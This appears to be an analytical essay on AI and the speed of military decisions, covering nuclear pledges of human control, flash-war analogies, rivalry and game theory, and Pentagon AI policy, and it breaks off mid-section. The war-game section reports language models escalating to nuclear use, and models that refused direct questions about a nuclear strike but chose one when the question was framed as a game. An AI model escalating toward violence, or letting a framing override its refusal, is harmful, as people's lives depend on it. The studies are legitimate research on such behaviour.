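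The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 removed some of the fastest missiles. In 1983 the United States had begun deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could hit targets in the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes or less. The Soviet Union already had missiles aimed at Western Europe. The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them by 1991. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* traces the treaty partly to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The treaty did not cover missiles on ships, submarines or aircraft, so it did not end the danger of very short warnings.

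The United States withdrew in August 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied. Russia then said it would not deploy such missiles unless the United States did. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and in August 2025 it said it no longer felt bound by its promise. In November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin repeated the words of 1985 in a joint statement and agreed to discuss nuclear risks. Mint reports that they set no timetable and that the statement mentioned no agreement to reduce their arsenals.

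A hotline gives leaders a way to use the time they have. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a message between Washington and Moscow could take half a day to arrive, because staff had to encode, send, decode and translate it. The two governments set up a direct link the following year. In Isegoria's *Don’t speak directly at him, but speak seriously to some serious audience* (2026), Schelling describes it as a leased transatlantic cable with a teletype machine at each end. Some people were surprised that nothing like it already existed, since anyone could make a telephone call over 3,000 miles. But a leader still has to answer, and the other side has to believe him. In February 2023, for example, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

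AI may make governments less confident that their submarines would survive an attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe fears that very advanced AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or make missile defence nearly perfect. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures would defeat these methods. But a government that believed its submarines were exposed, even wrongly, might be quick to fire in a crisis. In the invented example, this belief would make a calm government nervous. Better sensors could therefore put governments under pressure to act quickly, even if the technology did not speed up decision-making itself.

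### Promises of human control

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The seven states' promises differ, as the Arms Control Association's July 2026 factsheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* shows.

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise in August 2022, when they committed to human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" seems to cover some of the work that precedes a decision. The Trump administration repeated much of this language in May 2026. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping referred only to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons in November 2024. Russia says human judgment plays a decisive role, but it opposes using the phrase "meaningful human control"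 in international agreements because the law doesn't define it. India's foreign secretary promised in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control, and Pakistan has said it supports the principle.

On 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi discussed the wider use of military AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later told CNBC that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, which Trump and his officials call "superintelligence". According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported a vaguer remark by Xi, that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written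 statement from the talks contains the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance.

Even if kept, a promise of human control would not give leaders more time to decide. Under most of these statements, a president who has ten minutes to approve an option that software has ranked first is still in control. The Arms Control Association has since argued, in *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*, that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but "woefully insufficient".

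The promises do rule out handing the launch decision to a machine, a step that Rendall and colleagues think might tempt a weaker state that is losing ground. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" as a precedent. Russian officers later said this system could pass launch authority to a small crew in a bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and the leadership stopped answering. It may have reduced the pressure for haste, because Soviet leaders could wait out a doubtful warning knowing that someone would retaliate if they died. That benefit depended on the sensors working and on a crew that could still refuse to launch.

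### Flash war

Some analysts worry that a crisis could move too fast even for a ten-minute decision. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, popularised the term *flash war* for fighting in which automated systems on both sides react to each other before people can step in. Suppose an unmanned patrol boat mistakes a turn by an enemy boat for an attack and fires. The enemy's software fires back at the boat and at the drone that guided it. More systems join in, each following its instructions, and the commanders learn from reports of losses that they are at war.

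Nobody has documented such a war. The usual model is the American stock market on 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by about 9 percent from its previous close and recovered most of the loss within about 20 minutes. The joint report of the two US market regulators describes roughly this sequence:

1. Prices were already falling when a fund company's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It aimed to sell at 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.
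2. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells in fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and resold them to each other. In one period of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but they ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with.
3. The selling program treated this activity as a sign of a busy market, so it sold faster.
4. The exchange's software stopped trading in these contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover.

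Some researchers think the regulators overemphasized the fund's program. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with fake orders. But most accounts agree that the programs could each follow their rules and together produce a result none of their owners wanted.

In some ways, war would be worse than the market crash. The exchange could pause trading for everyone, but no one can pause two enemy forces. The exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, but no one can undo the sinking of a ship. And a low share price attracts buyers, who push it back up, whereas losses in a battle can give both governments a reason to continue.

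In other ways the comparison exaggerates the danger. The trading programs were all allowed to act within milliseconds and responded to the same prices. Most weapons still need a human order, and they take time to reach their targets and eventually run out of ammunition, so two distant fleets can't fight at the speed of a computer. The analogy fits best where automated forces are already close together and allowed to fire, or in cyber operations, where an attack can arrive almost instantly. Even there, a battle might break out within minutes, but governments would still have to decide whether to go to war over it.

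### War games and simulated crises

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research organisation RAND, describes a game in which people played governments in a future crisis in Asia, where AI and autonomous weapons were common. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to show resolve, sometimes by giving up human control. A single game can suggest what might happen in a crisis, but not how often.

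Since then, researchers have replaced the players with language models. This allows them to run a crisis many times, but it tests the models instead of people. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, five models each played eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. Every model escalated, sometimes suddenly, and the researchers found no reliable pattern.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of this experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They ran the game ten times in each condition. Making the model's output less random cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. Asking it to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score by 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76. Each change involved only a few words or one setting, and Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such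 models are premature. But they tested only one model, and if a short instruction can lower its escalation score, a careless one might raise it.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the study that bears most directly on deadlines. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each model assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, which didn't have to match the announcement. Payne scored the actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but didn't show the models the scores. To represent accidents, the game sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one and told only the side that had made the move.

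Nine games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. Six of those ended well before the deadline because one side won outright.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 21.6 turns | 11.1 turns |
| GPT-5.2's wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude's wins against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
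| GPT-5.2's median highest score | 175 | 900 |

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. Without a deadline it was usually restrained and reached 450, the score for limited nuclear use, in only 17 percent of its games, but with a deadline it reached or passed that score in every game. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then ordered several nuclear strikes in the nineteenth, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

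The deadlines may not have caused all of this. Payne acknowledges that he didn't vary them separately from the scenarios. The instructions in one deadline scenario said that the side that struck first would probably survive and the other would face annihilation. Another said that defeat meant the destruction of the regime and that "all options must be considered". These instructions described situations that rewarded haste, so it isn't surprising that the models responded accordingly. A better test would use the same scenario with and without a deadline.

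A deadline in this game meant that a losing side would soon have no more chances to recover. It didn't give the models less time to think, since they went through the same steps in each turn whether the game lasted 12 turns or 40. The result is therefore evidence about how the models act when they are running out of chances, but it is little evidence about what happens when an official has five minutes instead of an hour.

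The models didn't always attack, even when acting quickly gave an advantage. In the scenario where the first to strike would survive, Gemini chose all-out war by the fourth turn of one game. In another game of that scenario, Claude de-escalated in the fourth turn on the grounds that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack.

Some of the most alarming figures need careful interpretation. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games, but he counts every action scored 450 or higher, including a threat against cities (850) and preparations for a final strike (950). Nuclear weapons may therefore have actually been used in fewer games. He also finds that no model chose one of the eight concessions, but the rules generally gave territory to the side that chose the more extreme action, so backing down was usually a way to lose.

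*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found far less nuclear use with a different design. It gave eight models 9,514 versions of 151 short scenarios, five times each. About half of the scenarios concerned escalation, and in those every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. GPT-5.2, which was in both studies, chose nuclear threats or use only 4.2 percentage points more often when Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. Much of the difference from Payne's results may arise because a model answering a single question has no losing position to escape and no opponent to out-escalate.

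The answers were also unstable. All five attempts matched for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. Changing the country from the United States to North Korea raised the average rate of nuclear threats and use from 10 to 31 percent. Some of that increase may reflect real differences in strategy between countries. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* reports that some models in another study recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. That study, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), asked nine models to make only the last move of a ten-round game in which the enemy couldn't retaliate. Several models had refused to discuss a nuclear strike when asked directly, but they all agreed to play the game.

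These results are weak evidence of how governments behave. Jensen and colleagues didn't give their scenarios to people, so nobody knows whether experts would have chosen fewer threats or been more consistent. They cite an earlier game about a conflict between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but that game had no nuclear options. Real leaders can also ask for more information, call an ally or stall, and they have families in the cities that the enemy would hit. The results are more useful to an officer who plans to ask a model for options in a crisis. She should at least ask it more than once if the same prompt can produce a blockade on one run and a nuclear threat on another.

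## The argument that acceleration is inevitable

Officials can accept that haste is dangerous and still believe their country has to hurry, because a slower country might lose to a faster one. At its strongest, the argument runs like this:

1. AI makes faster military decisions possible.
2. A force that decides more slowly than its opponent may lose the war.
3. At least one rival will therefore use AI to decide faster.
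4. No agreement can prevent this, because the speed comes from software that outsiders can't inspect.
5. So every country that takes its defence seriously has to speed up too.

According to this argument, two governments might speed up their military decisions even if both would prefer slower ones, because neither can be sure the other will hold back.

*Strong inevitability* is the claim that technology by itself forces acceleration. *Conditional inevitability* is the claim that rivals must accelerate as long as they compete without enforceable limits. The five steps support only the conditional claim, since they wouldn't apply to a country without rivals, or to rivals who could hold each other to a limit. Governments can only adapt if the strong claim is true, but they can also try to change the conditions if only the conditional claim is true.

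### What its supporters say

Michèle Flournoy, the Pentagon's top policy official under Obama, comes close to the strong version in *AI Is Already at War* (2023). She writes that "stopping American AI progress is impossible", because the mathematics is available everywhere, many people have the skills, and both curiosity and profit drive research. But her claim is about AI in general, and a country could have the best AI companies in the world while its army still took a day to approve a strike.

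Flournoy's argument becomes conditional when she turns to the armed forces. She argues that the Pentagon must "accelerate—not slow" its adoption of responsible AI because China might learn to increase the tempo of its operations beyond what the United States can match. She lists obstacles to adoption, including a shortage of technical staff, rigid budgets and weak testing. She even expects lawmakers to "suspend or prohibit" the use of military AI if it causes a disaster before the public trusts it, so she doesn't really think the technology is unstoppable. She also wants stricter safeguards and talks with China. She discloses that she has advised two companies that work on military AI.

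Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, was blunter in December 2023. "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," he told a defence conference, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. He thought people could supervise the AI, but that a force whose people tried to intervene would lose. General David Allvin, the Air Force chief of staff, told the same conference that "the changing character of war is speed", but he wanted algorithms to prepare the data so that human analysts could make the decision.

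Kendall has since put it differently. *Let the AI do it* (Military Times, 2026) quotes him saying in July that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, "let the AI do it", but "you got to be confident of that". Here he judges AI by the quality of its decisions. By that standard, a military may have good reason to wait, because gaining that confidence requires testing.

Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, expects differences in the quality and speed of decisions to "prove to be decisive". She thinks acting at the speed of AI brings more advantage than waiting for slow-moving international norms. But even she would keep people in the loop for decisions that commit a country to escalation, where a mistake would do the most harm.

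Opponents of autonomous weapons have made much the same prediction. In 2015 AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". They wanted governments to prevent the race, while Flournoy, who fears the same competition, recommends winning it, so the prediction alone is not enough to decide who is right.

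### Which deadlines a force can move

AI clearly makes some decisions faster, although a single slow step can hold up the rest of the kill chain. It is less clear that a slower force would lose, because that depends on the decision being made.

The argument is strongest for incoming missiles. A warship's radar can't detect a missile flying just above the waves until the missile comes over the horizon. If the radar is $h_1$ metres above the sea and the missile $h_2$ metres, this happens at a distance in kilometres of roughly

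$$d = 4.12\left(\sqrt{h_1} + \sqrt{h_2}\right)$$

A ship's radar 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away. The curve of the earth hides the missile until then, and no government policy can change that. At 850 metres per second, the missile reaches the ship in about 32 seconds. In that time the crew has to identify it, choose a weapon and fire early enough for the interceptor to meet it. If a rule required a two-minute review, the missile would hit the ship before the review ended.

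Even here, earlier detection can be an alternative to faster decisions. An aircraft carrying a radar at 3,000 metres would detect the same missile about 235 kilometres away, giving the crew about four and a half minutes. The fleet may not have an aircraft to spare, and the enemy may shoot it down. But while physics determines how much time a crew has in a given position, governments have some choice over which positions they put crews in.

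An opinion article in The Cipher Brief (2026) makes a similar argument about cyber defence. It uses figures from the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of how long attackers take to exploit a software flaw after it is disclosed. The average time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will fall to an hour by the end of 2026 and a minute by 2028.

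Suppose a person needs eight hours to review each repair before installing it. When attackers took a month to break in, the review used about 1 percent of the available time. When they take a day, it uses a third, and when they take an hour, they get in seven hours before the review is over. The article therefore concludes that in some narrow areas the decision to remove people has "already been made by the math".

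The figures don't quite prove that, because they measure how soon somebody first exploits a flaw somewhere. A particular military network may be attacked later or be able to disconnect the weak part. But if the trend continues, waiting for a person to approve every repair will be hard to justify. A bad repair installed by software may also do only temporary damage, because staff can often restore the old version. The article treats lethal strikes as a harder case and says that most defence decisions should stay with people. Where a person can't really check what the machine proposes, the article recommends either slowing the system or narrowing its task until the person can, or admitting that the machine decides and designing controls for that.

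The argument is much weaker for planned strikes on fixed targets, as the 2026 campaign against Iran suggests. The enemy will move its aircraft and missile launchers once the bombing starts, so a defender of speed could answer that the first day of a war is different. But staff who have checked the fixed targets in advance can give the mobile ones priority that day.

A country can automate its missile defences and still require an hour's review before it bombs a building. The argument for inevitability therefore requires a reason why speed in a few urgent tasks would spread to the rest.

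### How competition selects technologies

One possible reason is that competition gradually weeds out whoever is slow. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a theory of this kind, which he called *military–economic adaptationism*. Its logic resembles natural selection:

- Societies adopt different technologies, and different ways of organising themselves around them, for all sorts of reasons.
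- Some of these make a society richer or stronger in war.
- Societies that lack them fall behind, and then they copy the others, submit to them or disappear.
- Over time, the technologies that help in war and trade spread, even if few people wanted the resulting world.

Dafoe treats this argument as a special case of a broader theory in which something always selects among technologies. Outcomes look determined in advance when war and trade are the main forces of selection, but when they aren't, the values and politics of particular groups can decide. He thinks both kinds of explanation can be right, depending above all on the scale of analysis. The deterministic one works best for many societies over long periods, while someone who studies a single ministry for a few years will mostly see people arguing and making choices.

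Under the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan faced no serious foreign threat for about two centuries and did little to improve its firearms. American warships arrived in 1853 to demand access to its ports, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army and navy. Guns had been available all along, but the competition was new, which fits conditional inevitability and counts against the strong version.

China's experience in the same century shows that a state can lose to its rivals for half a century without adapting quickly. The Qing empire lost wars to Britain in 1842 and to Britain and France in 1860. It bought modern ships and guns, but its government changed far less than Japan's, and it lost to Japan in 1895.

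Dafoe's theory leaves the most room for choice at the scale of a defence ministry deciding this year how long officers should examine each target. It also predicts that whatever brings military and economic success will spread, and that may not be speed. If fast targeting wastes munitions, or drives allies away by killing civilians, competition should eventually eliminate it.

### What two centuries of data show

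The best statistical evidence about rivalry comes from Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System*, which examines why many countries adopt many technologies quickly in some periods and slowly in others. It starts from the fact that new technology usually hurts somebody. Railways hurt canal owners, for example, who lobby the government to block them.

In Milner and Solstad's model, the government weighs lobbying by firms that oppose new technology against the risk of a dispute with another country. If one country is much stronger, the weaker one backs down. If they are close in strength, technology can decide the outcome. Milner and Solstad argue that when power is spread more evenly, more countries are close in strength and disputes are more likely. The government then gains more from new technology, and the firms that oppose it have less reason to lobby, because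 they would also suffer if their country lost a dispute.

To test this, they measured how concentrated power was in each year. They took each country's average share of six resources, including population, military spending and energy use, and combined the shares in a standard index:

$$\text{concentration} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i \pi_i^2 - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}}$$

Here $\pi_i$ is country $i$'s share, and $n$ is the number of countries. The index is 0 if every country has an equal share and 1 if one country has everything. They compared the index with the spread of 20 technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008.

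When the concentration index fell by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, the use of new technologies per person grew by 5.6 percent a year instead of 4.26, fast enough to double in about 12 years instead of 16. Changes in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption, but not vice versa. Milner and Solstad accept that this sequence doesn't prove causation.

The Swedish case makes it more plausible that the threat of war was the cause. For more than 25 years the Swedish parliament rejected proposals for state-funded railways, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, and parliament soon agreed to pay. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. It was already well known that railways could carry troops, so parliament changed its position because politicians had become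 more worried, not because the technology had become more useful.

This is good evidence for only a mild form of conditional inevitability. Rivalry led countries to adopt technology somewhat sooner, but the Swedes could still refuse for a quarter of a century. The evidence is also about the speed of adoption and doesn't directly show an effect on tempo. An army could install AI faster because it fears a rival, then use it to give officers more time for each decision. Milner and Solstad also warn that their theory may fit cutting-edge and military-critical technology less well, because powerful states may cooperate to keep it from others.

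The pressure to adopt new technology seems stronger for weapons in general. The Journal of Politics Blog's *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness* reports that since at least 1850, non-Western countries have generally adopted new arms much faster than other new technology. This supports the prediction that rivals will buy military AI, but it isn't evidence of how long their officers will take to approve a strike.

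### Chinese thinking about AI and tempo

For American officials the rival is usually China, but they disagree about how it compares with the United States. According to the article in The Cipher Brief, adversaries are moving towards machine speed faster than the United States. Kendall said in 2023 that the United States was still ahead but that its lead was shrinking. Flournoy thinks that few people would trade America's position in AI for China's. She also writes that China may not accept the same ethical limits on autonomous weapons, which is a reasonable worry but not a finding about what China has done.

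Chinese military writers take speed seriously. In 2017 the American analyst Elsa Kania reported that some expected a "battlefield singularity", when combat becomes too fast for humans to follow. China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon". The Pentagon's reports on China describe a newer concept, multi-domain precision warfare, in which a network uses AI to quickly find weak points in an enemy's forces so that Chinese units can jointly strike them.

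Chinese officials also describe the competition much as American officials do, with the roles reversed. The white paper accused the United States of pursuing "absolute military superiority" and warned that China risked falling a technological generation behind. Each government can therefore cite the other's programmes as the reason for its own.

Some of China's reasons for accelerating have little to do with American speed. Since about 2015 the Chinese military press has complained of the "five incapables", meaning officers who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Software that recommends a plan appeals to an army that doubts its officers, and would do so even if the United States slowed down. Chinese forces haven't fought a major war since 1979, so nobody knows how their officers would use such software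 in combat.

China also accepts some delay for political reasons. Commanders share authority with political commissars, and Communist Party committees make important decisions collectively, although a commander can act alone in an emergency. If every serious military had to maximise its tempo, abolishing this arrangement would be an obvious step. The party keeps it because it values control of the army more than speed.

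Chinese experts also have doubts about the technology. In 2024 Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles and found writers who doubted that the armed forces had the data, secure networks and testing methods that AI-driven warfare would need. In a 2021 paper for a United Nations conference on weapons, the Chinese government warned that military AI could lead to miscalculation and escalation, and urged major powers not to seek absolute military advantage.

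This evidence is hard to weigh because governments write diplomatic papers partly to restrain their rivals, and officers may write about future war to impress their superiors. Neither kind of writing shows how long a Chinese headquarters takes to approve a strike. On this evidence, China will probably use AI to speed up parts of its targeting, but it is much less certain that it will remove human review wherever it can.

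Militaries may also have more time than the word "race" suggests. Paul Scharre, who popularised the term "flash war", told Luisa Rodriguez in a 2025 interview that competition could eventually push people out of the loop, but he expects a battlefield singularity to take decades.

### Whether agreement is impossible

Software makes a limit on speed harder to enforce than a limit on missiles. Inspectors can count missile launchers, and an army needs months or years to build more. But if two headquarters were identical except that one required a ten-minute review of every target, satellite images wouldn't show which one had the requirement. The slower headquarters could also delete the requirement overnight, so its rival would have to worry about a sudden change even if the limit were currently being followed.

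The diplomatic record looks discouraging too. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that only 35 of the 85 countries at a February summit in Spain signed a list of 20 principles. The number had risen to 40 by late February, according to RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, but the 2024 summit's document had received more than 60 endorsements. The United States, which had endorsed both earlier documents, and China, which had endorsed the first, did not endorse this one.

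But the difficulty of inspecting software can't explain that failure, because the principles weren't binding and involved no inspections. Waldersee reports that some countries hesitated because of tensions between the United States and its European allies. The American position also changed between 2024 and 2026, although software was just as hard to inspect in both years.

Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) makes a more careful version of the objection, arguing that traditional arms control is poorly suited to artificial general intelligence. That term means AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people, a much broader subject than the speed of targeting. The report still proposes other arrangements, such as a "cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Rivals have sometimes managed such arrangements.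 Milner and Solstad cite studies showing that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to limit the spread of nuclear technology during the Cold War.

Governments can also hold back without an agreement if they think speed would hurt them. Germany, Britain and the United States all had large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War, but none used it in battle against the others. Each knew the other side could retaliate with gas.

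### A race between two states

A simple game with illustrative numbers shows when rivalry forces both sides to speed up. Two states, A and B, each choose between fast and slow military decisions. If only one goes fast, it gains 4 and the other loses 6. If both make the same choice, neither gains an advantage. But fast decisions cause accidents, such as a strike on the wrong ship that starts a wider war, so each state that goes fast adds an expected loss of $r$ from accidents to both states.

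| | B goes slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slow** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −6 − r, B: 4 − r |
| **A goes fast** | A: 4 − r, B: −6 − r | A: −2r, B: −2r |

If B goes slow, A does better by going fast when $4 - r > 0$, so when $r$ is below 4. If B goes fast, A does better by going fast too when $-2r > -6 - r$, so when $r$ is below 6. B's position is the same. A's results for three values of $r$ are:

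| | r = 2 | r = 5 | r = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A fast | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| Only B fast | −8 | −11 | −13 |
| Both fast | −4 | −10 | −14 |

With $r = 2$, A and B should each go fast whatever the other does. They both end up with −4, although they would both get 0 if both went slow. The argument for inevitability describes this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, used that term at the summit in Spain.

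With $r = 5$, A should copy whatever B does. If both are slow, neither gains by speeding up, because it would get −1 instead of 0. If both are fast, neither gains by slowing down, because it would get −11 instead of −10. Restraint and racing are both stable, and what happens depends on what each expects of the other. If A thinks that B will go fast with probability $q$, A should go fast when

$$q > \frac{r-4}{2}$$

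For $r = 5$, that means a probability above one half, so A only has to think that B is more likely than not to be racing.

With $r = 7$, going slow is better whatever the other side does. A state that wanted only to protect itself would slow down on its own, without a treaty or inspections.

The argument for inevitability therefore assumes that accidents do little harm compared with the advantage of speed. Nobody has measured $r$ for military AI, so governments have to act on what they believe it to be. If $r$ is really 7 but both governments believe it is 2, they both go fast only because of that belief, and each gets −14 when it expected −4. The opposite mistake would help them, because if $r$ is really 2 and both believe it is 7, they both go slow and get 0 instead of −4.

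The two governments can end up racing even if both know the true value of $r$. Suppose it is 5, but each thinks the other believes it is 2. Each then expects the other to go fast and does the same. Public statements matter because rivals read them for clues about these beliefs. In a January 2026 memorandum quoted by Lawfare, Hegseth told the Pentagon to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A Chinese planner who read this would have good reason to think Washington puts $r$ low.

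Believing in a race can also raise $r$ itself. Scharre argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that there is no AI arms race, but that competitors who think they are in one may test too little and deploy unsafe systems. Those systems would cause more accidents, and less testing would make it harder for each government to estimate how likely accidents are.

The game leaves out some things that make racing more likely. In it, an accident hurts both sides equally. A state suffers the same harm from its rival's accidents whether it goes fast or slow, so its only reason to hold back is the harm its own accidents do to itself. If each side's accidents take 2 points from itself and 7 from its enemy, both race and both end up with −9. The people killed in the school at Minab were Iranians, and a government may give such deaths less weight than those of its own citizens.

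It also assumes that the two states choose only once. Suppose instead that after every round there is a 90 percent chance of another, and that each state goes slow until it discovers that the other is going fast, then goes fast for good. Take $r = 2$, the case where racing seemed unavoidable. A state that cheats gains 2 per round until its rival finds out, and both get −4 per round after that. If discovery takes $k$ rounds, cheating doesn't pay as long as

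$$0.9^k \ge \frac{1}{3}$$

This holds for up to ten rounds. Restraint can therefore survive even if the rivals are slow to detect cheating, though the honest side loses 8 in every round before it finds out. If the honest side could lose the war by being slower for a single round, it would have no later round in which to respond, and its threat to respond wouldn't deter cheating.

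## The argument that acceleration is a political choice

Even if rivalry pushes a government to hurry, somebody in that government has to give the orders. People who regard acceleration as a political choice start from those orders and argue that:

1. A force can use the same technology at several tempos.
2. The tempo it actually uses results from decisions that identifiable people made.
3. Those people could have decided otherwise at a bearable cost.
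4. They therefore have to answer for the tempo, as they would for any other policy.

Most of the disagreement is about what a military would lose by slowing down. If a general could have slowed down only by losing the war, he still made a decision, but few people would blame him for it.

Some writers use "political" in a weaker sense, to describe the effects of acceleration rather than its cause. In *The Politics of Speed*, an April 2026 essay for United Nations University, Tshilidzi Marwala calls the collapse of decision time "inherently political" because it removes the usual chances for diplomacy. But a drought also has political effects without anyone choosing it, so showing that acceleration is a choice requires identifying who made it.

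The same technology can be used at different tempos. US forces had Maven throughout the Iran campaign, but they struck 1,000 targets on the first day and about 220 a day over the last nine days. In 2003, commanders slowed the Patriot batteries' firing process twice within a few weeks without changing the equipment. Commanders have less freedom when a missile is 30 seconds away, but most of a campaign does not involve such short deadlines.

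Official claims about the Iran campaign also describe more than one speed. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee that the Pentagon's software had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also said the time to synchronise targeting in the Middle East had fallen "from weeks to hours". If both statements are true, they must refer to different steps. And if part of the process still takes hours, commanders can decide how much of that time to spend on checking.

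### What Hegseth ordered

The best evidence that identifiable people chose to accelerate is the Pentagon's AI strategy, a memorandum dated 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). In it, Pete Hegseth tells his commanders to expect a long race over military AI, "and therefore speed wins".

Whether speed wins the race depends on what the race is for. Speed wins by definition if the goal is to install a new model first. But a force can do that and still lose a war, because the model is unreliable or because something other than analysis was limiting the force.

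In the public text, Hegseth mentions adversaries but doesn't name any or estimate how fast they are moving. He writes that the race is "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in America's private sector. That fits poorly with the idea that foreign rivals set the pace, although the classified annexes may contain more about them.

He also tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". AI researchers use *alignment* to mean getting a system to do what people intend. Hegseth doesn't define the term or estimate either risk. He doesn't distinguish a program that drafts letters from one that ranks targets, though a mistake in ranking targets could kill people.

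His main orders concern different kinds of speed:

| Order | What it would speed up |
|---|---|
| Put new AI models into service within 30 days of their public release | Adoption |
| Let a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" waive requirements that aren't in statute | Adoption |
| Justify any refusal of the AI office's data requests within seven days | Adoption |
| Demonstrate seven "pace-setting projects" within six months | Adoption |
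| Turn technical intelligence into new weapons "in hours not years" | Adoption |
| Develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" | Combat tempo and throughput |
| Report "operational cycle-time" for every project each month | Either, depending on the cycle |

Most of this is about adoption speed. Hegseth doesn't tell officers how long to spend on a target or commanders how many targets to strike. The clearest exception is the project for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, because it covers the kill chain directly.

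Faster adoption can still change what happens in combat. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate when they slow fielding, and he wants officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. If a targeting program enters service with less testing, more of the targets it proposes may be wrong. Reviewers would then need more time per decision to keep mistakes from increasing.

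The board can't waive an act of Congress, but it can waive non-statutory requirements, and the Pentagon wrote many of its safeguards itself. Read literally, that power could extend to parts of Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, though Hegseth doesn't mention the directive.

He does assign responsibility. Each project gets a "single accountable leader" with an aggressive timeline, and the AI office ranks a wider group of AI efforts by "speed and impact". The office must also measure how much people use the systems and how they affect missions. The public text requires no measure of mistaken targets or civilian harm, so a project leader can be held accountable for delays without anyone having to report how often the system is wrong.

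President Trump's memorandum on national security AI, signed on 5 June, has a similar imbalance. Kane and Chaudhry write that one of its four pillars is assurance, meaning that AI should be reliable, controllable and lawful, but that the memorandum assigns this work to no office and directs no money to it. It also repeats the demand to deploy new models within a month.

### The Navy's measure of speed

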